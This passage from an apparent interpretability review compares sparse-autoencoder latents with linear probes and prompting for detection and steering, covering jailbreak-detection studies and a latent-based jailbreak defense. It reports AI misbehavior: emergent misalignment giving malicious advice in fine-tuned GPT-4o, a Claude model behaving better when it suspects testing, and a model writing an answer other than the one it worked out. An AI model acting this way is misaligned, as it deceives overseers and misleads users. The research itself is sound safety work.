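A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The ordinary models included Pythia-70M, so this too is evidence about small networks.

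To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of which quotation mark opened a string and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. Both experiments used an ordinary model with only four layers. For frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart on one narrow subject, such as deception, which would save compute but explain only part of the model.

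### What grows with the subject model?

| | Most capable subject | Main result | What grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Error of 0.217 | Number of latents, and parameters per latent |
| Natural language autoencoder | Claude Mythos Preview | 60–80% of variance in three earlier Claude models | Size and ability of the verbalizer |
| Jacobian lens | Claude | Blocking the J-space impairs multi-step reasoning | Cost of running the model, but probably not the number of patterns |
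| Weight-sparse transformer | Small Python models | Circuits about 16 times smaller | The readable model itself |

Cross-layer transcoders share the main scaling problem of sparse autoencoders, which is the compute needed to learn rare concepts. Reading neurons directly avoids training a dictionary, but larger models use more neurons per token.

A natural language autoencoder scales differently because its two parts are copies of the subject model, so training and reading both take more compute as the model grows. If the number of training steps and the length of the descriptions stayed the same, the compute would remain a roughly constant multiple of what running the model takes. But nobody has established that larger models don't need more steps or longer descriptions. A 500-token description might leave out more of a larger model's activation, which would fit the lower explained variance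 for Opus 4.6.

The coverage test that Templeton and colleagues ran on Claude 3 Sonnet would be a good way to compare the two approaches. One could give a natural language autoencoder activations for the same kinds of concepts, such as London boroughs, and check how often its descriptions include the right name. If the verbalizer inherits the model's knowledge, its accuracy should fall much less steeply as concepts get rarer than the coverage of Claude's dictionaries did. The test would also have to count wrong names, because these descriptions are least reliable on specific details.

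## Are the features useful in large models?

If researchers already know what they want to detect or change, simpler tools usually work at least as well as sparse autoencoders. Most of the evidence for this comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The most impressive successes come from GPT-4o and Claude, where researchers used latents to find causes they hadn't thought of, but it is less clear that simpler methods would have missed them. No study seems to have run the same practical test on a matched series of models, so we don't know whether latents become more useful as models grow.

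### Detecting harmful requests

For detection, the usual alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation x:

score = w · x + b

Researchers run the subject model on labelled examples and adjust w and b until the examples with the property score higher than those without it. This takes very little compute and no dictionary. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

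In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to recognize prompts whose author wants help with something harmful, whether or not the model refuses. The training data included several jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The hardest test used new datasets, new jailbreaks and new types of harmless requests containing harmful text.

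In this test, the linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new data, and the latents did worse. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe can rely on any accidental pattern in its training data, while a classifier that uses only a few clear concepts should be less able to. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Combinations of about 20 latents were nearly perfect on data like the training set but distinctly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

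Some of the loss came from the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues compared a linear probe trained on reconstructed activations with one trained on the original activations. The AUROC of the probe on reconstructions was only 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower on the new data. On the new data, it ranked about 5% of pairs of positive and negative examples wrongly, compared with less than 0.1% for the probe on the original activations. An autoencoder can seem to preserve a property almost perfectly and still lose information needed to detect it in unfamiliar cases.

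It's also possible that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a combination of a few concepts. Suppose the best direction for detecting it is an equal mixture of 100 perpendicular latent directions. A single latent would have a cosine of 0.1 with that direction, and the best combination of 20 would have a cosine of 0.45, while a linear probe could learn the direction itself. If this is the reason, a probe that uses a few latents would do badly even with a perfect dictionary. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was the cause, or whether their autoencoders had missed the right concepts or learned them badly.

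The autoencoders did help prepare the test. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers then realized that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training any classifier. The linear probe also benefited from this cleaning, so the comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoders contributed.

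### More than 100 datasets

A single task could be a bad fit for latents, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Their main results are for Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

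For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods trained on the original activations, including logistic regression (a common type of linear probe) and small neural networks.

They also avoided the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test score, which lets some win by luck. Instead, they imagined a researcher who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and only then looks at the test set. They asked whether this researcher would do better with autoencoders among the methods. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would be slightly lower than without that option.

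Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that should favor latents:

| Difficulty | What they varied | Result for latents |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels corrupted | No meaningful improvement over logistic regression |
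| Changed test data | Other languages, altered names and harder examples, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

One latent is an example of the last kind of failure. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, responded to the bridge in several languages. Larger models might have more latents that work across languages, which would help with this kind of test, but one example from each model can't establish that.

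Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that latents slightly outperformed probes at detecting biology-related misuse. They used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while most probes use only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the latents' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the comparison was unfair because only the latents could use the whole prompt. When the researchers added a probe that learns which tokens to focus on, the latents' win rate fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni's team describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results initially misled them and the improvements disappeared when they looked hard for a strong alternative.

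Newer autoencoder designs didn't clearly help either. Among eight designs tested on Gemma 2 2B, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Are there exceptions?

Latents sometimes outperform probes on unfamiliar data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested how well Gemma 2 latents could identify questions that a model can answer from the given information. Probes did better on data like their training set. On other datasets, the latents' performance ranged from almost random to better than the probes', and the probes were also inconsistent.

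Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* reports a more practical success, finding personal information in text for the Japanese company Rakuten. Classifiers built on latents did better than other methods when trained on synthetic data and then used on real customer data. They also did better in languages other than English and when some labels were wrong. The setting is realistic, and these are the kinds of cases where latents were supposed to help. But Goodfire sells interpretability work, and this is its own account of one application. Even if latents have the advantage in only a few percent of tasks, some companies will find such a task.

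Lamsiyah and colleagues don't think the method of combining tokens can explain all the disagreement between studies. Studies with positive and negative results both examined it, but they differed in their data, the alternatives they considered and how they selected latents. A study would have to change these one at a time to show which of them matters.

### Steering and AxBench

An even simpler way to steer a model is to ask it for what you want. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A typical task is to make the model mention a given concept, such as baseball, while it answers an unrelated instruction. A language model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any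 of them gets 0 overall.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Latents scored below 0.2 on both models, while prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2B model and nearly 1.1 on the 9B model. The gap was wider on the 9B model because prompting improved and the latents didn't. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the autoencoders for the 2B model were trained on its base version rather than the instruction-tuned one. Larger models also follow instructions better, so prompting becomes more effective as models grow, even if the latents stay equally good.

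AxBench also tested how well latents detect concepts. Their average AUROC was about 0.70, compared with 0.94 for difference in means, a method that subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. Wu and colleagues took each latent's concept from an automated label, which might be wrong. When they instead used labelled examples to choose the latent for each concept, the AUROC rose to about 0.92, so much of the failure at detection came from the automated labels.

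### What the reply to AxBench changed

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad labels also explain much of the poor steering. Like AxBench, they used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, with autoencoders of 131,000 latents. But they took their labels from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", instead of asking a language model to describe each latent. They matched a latent to a tag if the latent was often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. After discarding rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches per forum.

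With these labels, latents steered about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, had in AxBench. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead used 100 random latents with their existing labels, the results were about as poor as AxBench's. This is good evidence that some latents can steer well and that AxBench's results understated how well.

According to the rest of the reply's title, autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines", but the latents still did worse than prompting. The match with LoRA is also less certain than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because tags such as "baseball" are simpler, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, while AxBench used one strength for all of them.

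Because the test keeps only the 50 best matches, it shows that a dictionary contains some latents that control the concepts in their labels. It doesn't measure how often the dictionary has a good latent for a particular concept, which a user who wants to steer the model needs to know. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and think latents are more useful for research than in products.

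Prompting isn't always the right comparison, since a developer may want to change a model that ignores instructions. But other ways of editing activations can also work better than editing latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of how well different methods could make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to the original activations and 42.3 when applied to latents. The two versions used different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap.

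### A defense that worked for another reason

Latents have also worked well for making models resist jailbreaks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba et al., 2026) tested a defense on four models and twelve attacks. The defense steers the model with latents whose activations change when a jailbreak is added to a harmful request. It worked better than the other defenses tested, especially on attacks not used to choose the latents, but it often needed tens or hundreds of latents.

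A later study suggests that the defense does not rely on clear concepts. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) repeated the selection on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, and found that 21 of the 25 selected latents responded to a token's position rather than to what the text meant. Steering with those 21 substantially improved the defense against a new attack, while steering with the four that responded to content had almost no effect.

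The defense is still useful if it stops attacks, but it is poor evidence that the autoencoder found the model's concept of a jailbreak. Nobody yet knows why changing these latents helps, so anyone relying on the defense has little basis for predicting which attacks might get past it.

### A persona in GPT-4o

The strongest example of features being useful in a large model comes from OpenAI. Researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, for example by giving malicious advice. They call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for its cause in GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

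Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in areas such as health and law. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 2 million latents to compare the model's activations before and after, and listed the latents whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these latents to see which ones affected its behavior.

The latent with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and reducing it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. Its activity also distinguished the misaligned models from the others, and in some cases it rose before behavioral tests detected a problem. Other latents in the list were related to sarcasm and satire.

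This is much more informative than a plausible label for a latent, because it suggests that training on wrong answers teaches the model to act like a kind of character it had already learned from its training text. That explanation fits the result that a few hundred good examples are enough to undo most of the damage.

A simpler method than a sparse autoencoder can also find a direction that controls emergent misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. They subtracted its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the original model caused misaligned behavior, and removing it from the fine-tuned model greatly reduced such behavior. The autoencoder also provided a description, because researchers can look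 up the ordinary text that activates a latent. It would be worth searching ordinary text for passages that activate the simpler direction too, to see whether they point to the same kind of character.

### Audits of Claude

Anthropic has used latents in its safety audits, which it describes in system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. It doesn't disclose the sizes of these models.

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025) reports that the model often remarked that it was being tested, which raised the worry that it behaved well only because it had noticed. The researchers compared latents from early and late in the last stage of training. Some of the latents that had strengthened most responded to fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This suggests that such tests overestimate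 how well the model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic examined cases where the model worked out one answer but kept writing another. Latents labeled as panic and frustration were active in some of them. This is weaker evidence, because a label describes the text that usually activates the latent. It doesn't show what the latent does in this situation, let alone that the model feels anything. In the case of the rigged calculation tool, natural language autoencoders first produced the explanation, and latents only supported it.

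These audits show that researchers find latents useful enough to keep using them on some of the most capable models. But an audit isn't a controlled comparison, and nobody repeated the Sonnet 4.5 audit without latents to see whether the researchers would reach the same conclusion. They would probably have suspected anyway that awareness of tests mattered, since it came up in the model's answers.

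### Do latents help when you don't know what to look for?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders often object that tests such as AxBench start from a named concept, while the main appeal of autoencoders is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend a probe when the target is known. They see a better case for autoencoders when a large vocabulary of latents makes new discoveries possible or helps answer many different questions.

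The cases in this section fit that argument fairly well. Latents lost most comparisons in which the target was known in advance. They did better at revealing that only harmless prompts contained questions and that wrong answers had strengthened a toxic persona in GPT-4o.

However, simple methods can sometimes make the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, even though it responded mostly to punctuation. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts in their dataset usually ended with a period and the human ones with a space. They could have learned this from an ordinary probe, which was also most active on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

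The same thing happened with a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A latent for ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels, and those labels turned out to be wrong. By the majority vote of three language models, about 25% of the dataset's labels were incorrect. Logistic regression also identified many of these errors, but here the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. The latent was not trained on the wrong labels, although the researchers used them to select it.

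Finding a hidden problem also depends on the dictionary having a latent for it. The dictionary in the auditing game with Claude 3.5 Haiku lacked one, and natural language autoencoders did better. Such a problem could easily be too rare in the training data to get a latent.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly individual successes. A fair test would give several teams the same misbehaving model and a limited amount of time. Some teams would get a dictionary, some would get only simple directions and the text that activates them, and some would get only the model's answers. If the teams with a dictionary found the cause of the misbehavior more often, that would show that latents have an advantage at discovery.

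### Does usefulness change with size?

Rahman's *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* covers the widest range of model sizes in a test of this kind. It compares linear probes on original activations with classifiers on latents in four open models. The latents did worse on all four. The gap in AUROC was by far the smallest on the largest model, but this does not clearly show that latents catch up as models grow, because the ratio of pairs misranked by latents to pairs misranked by probes was highest on that same model.

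| Subject model | AUROC, original activations | AUROC, latents | Gap | Wrongly ranked pairs, latents relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | 0.237 | 5.6 times |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | 0.213 | 3.7 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | 0.391 | 3.9 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.051 | Over 100 times |

The two measures disagree because the probe on the 70B model is almost perfect, so the task is too easy to show how much better a probe on that model could be. The four models also come from three generations of two families, and different groups trained their dictionaries. The score of 0.477 for Llama 3.1 8B is worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with that dictionary or with how the classifier carried over to new data. We therefore can't learn much about the effect of size from the table, which comes from a single author's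 preprint.

The other results don show that latents become more useful as models grow, because the tasks changed along with the models. Latents mostly failed on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and had their best successes on GPT-4o and Claude. But the studies of small models set a known target and compared latents with strong alternatives, while the studies of GPT-4o and Claude looked for an unknown cause and judged success by whether the explanation held up. If Kantamneni and colleagues had run their 113 tasks on GPT-4o, the latents might well have done worse than the alternatives there too.

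Companies and academic groups also differ in what they publish. An academic group can publish a careful negative result about an open model, but a company that searches a dictionary for the cause of some strange behavior and finds nothing has little to report. We therefore can't tell how many searches failed for each one that succeeded. Companies can also afford wider dictionaries, have access to earlier versions of their models, and employ many of the people who developed these methods. Any of these advantages could explain their successes even if model size played no part.

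Gemma 3 would allow a much better test, since its five sizes all have published autoencoders. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* reports latents for test awareness and murderous intent in the 27B model that can be used to change its behavior. Researchers could look for the same concepts in the smaller models. To test detection, they would need tasks hard enough that a linear probe makes mistakes even on the 27B model, and they should give every method the same labelled examples at each size. To test discovery, they could fine-tune all five models on the same faulty data, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and see at which sizes a dictionary helps people find out what went wrong.
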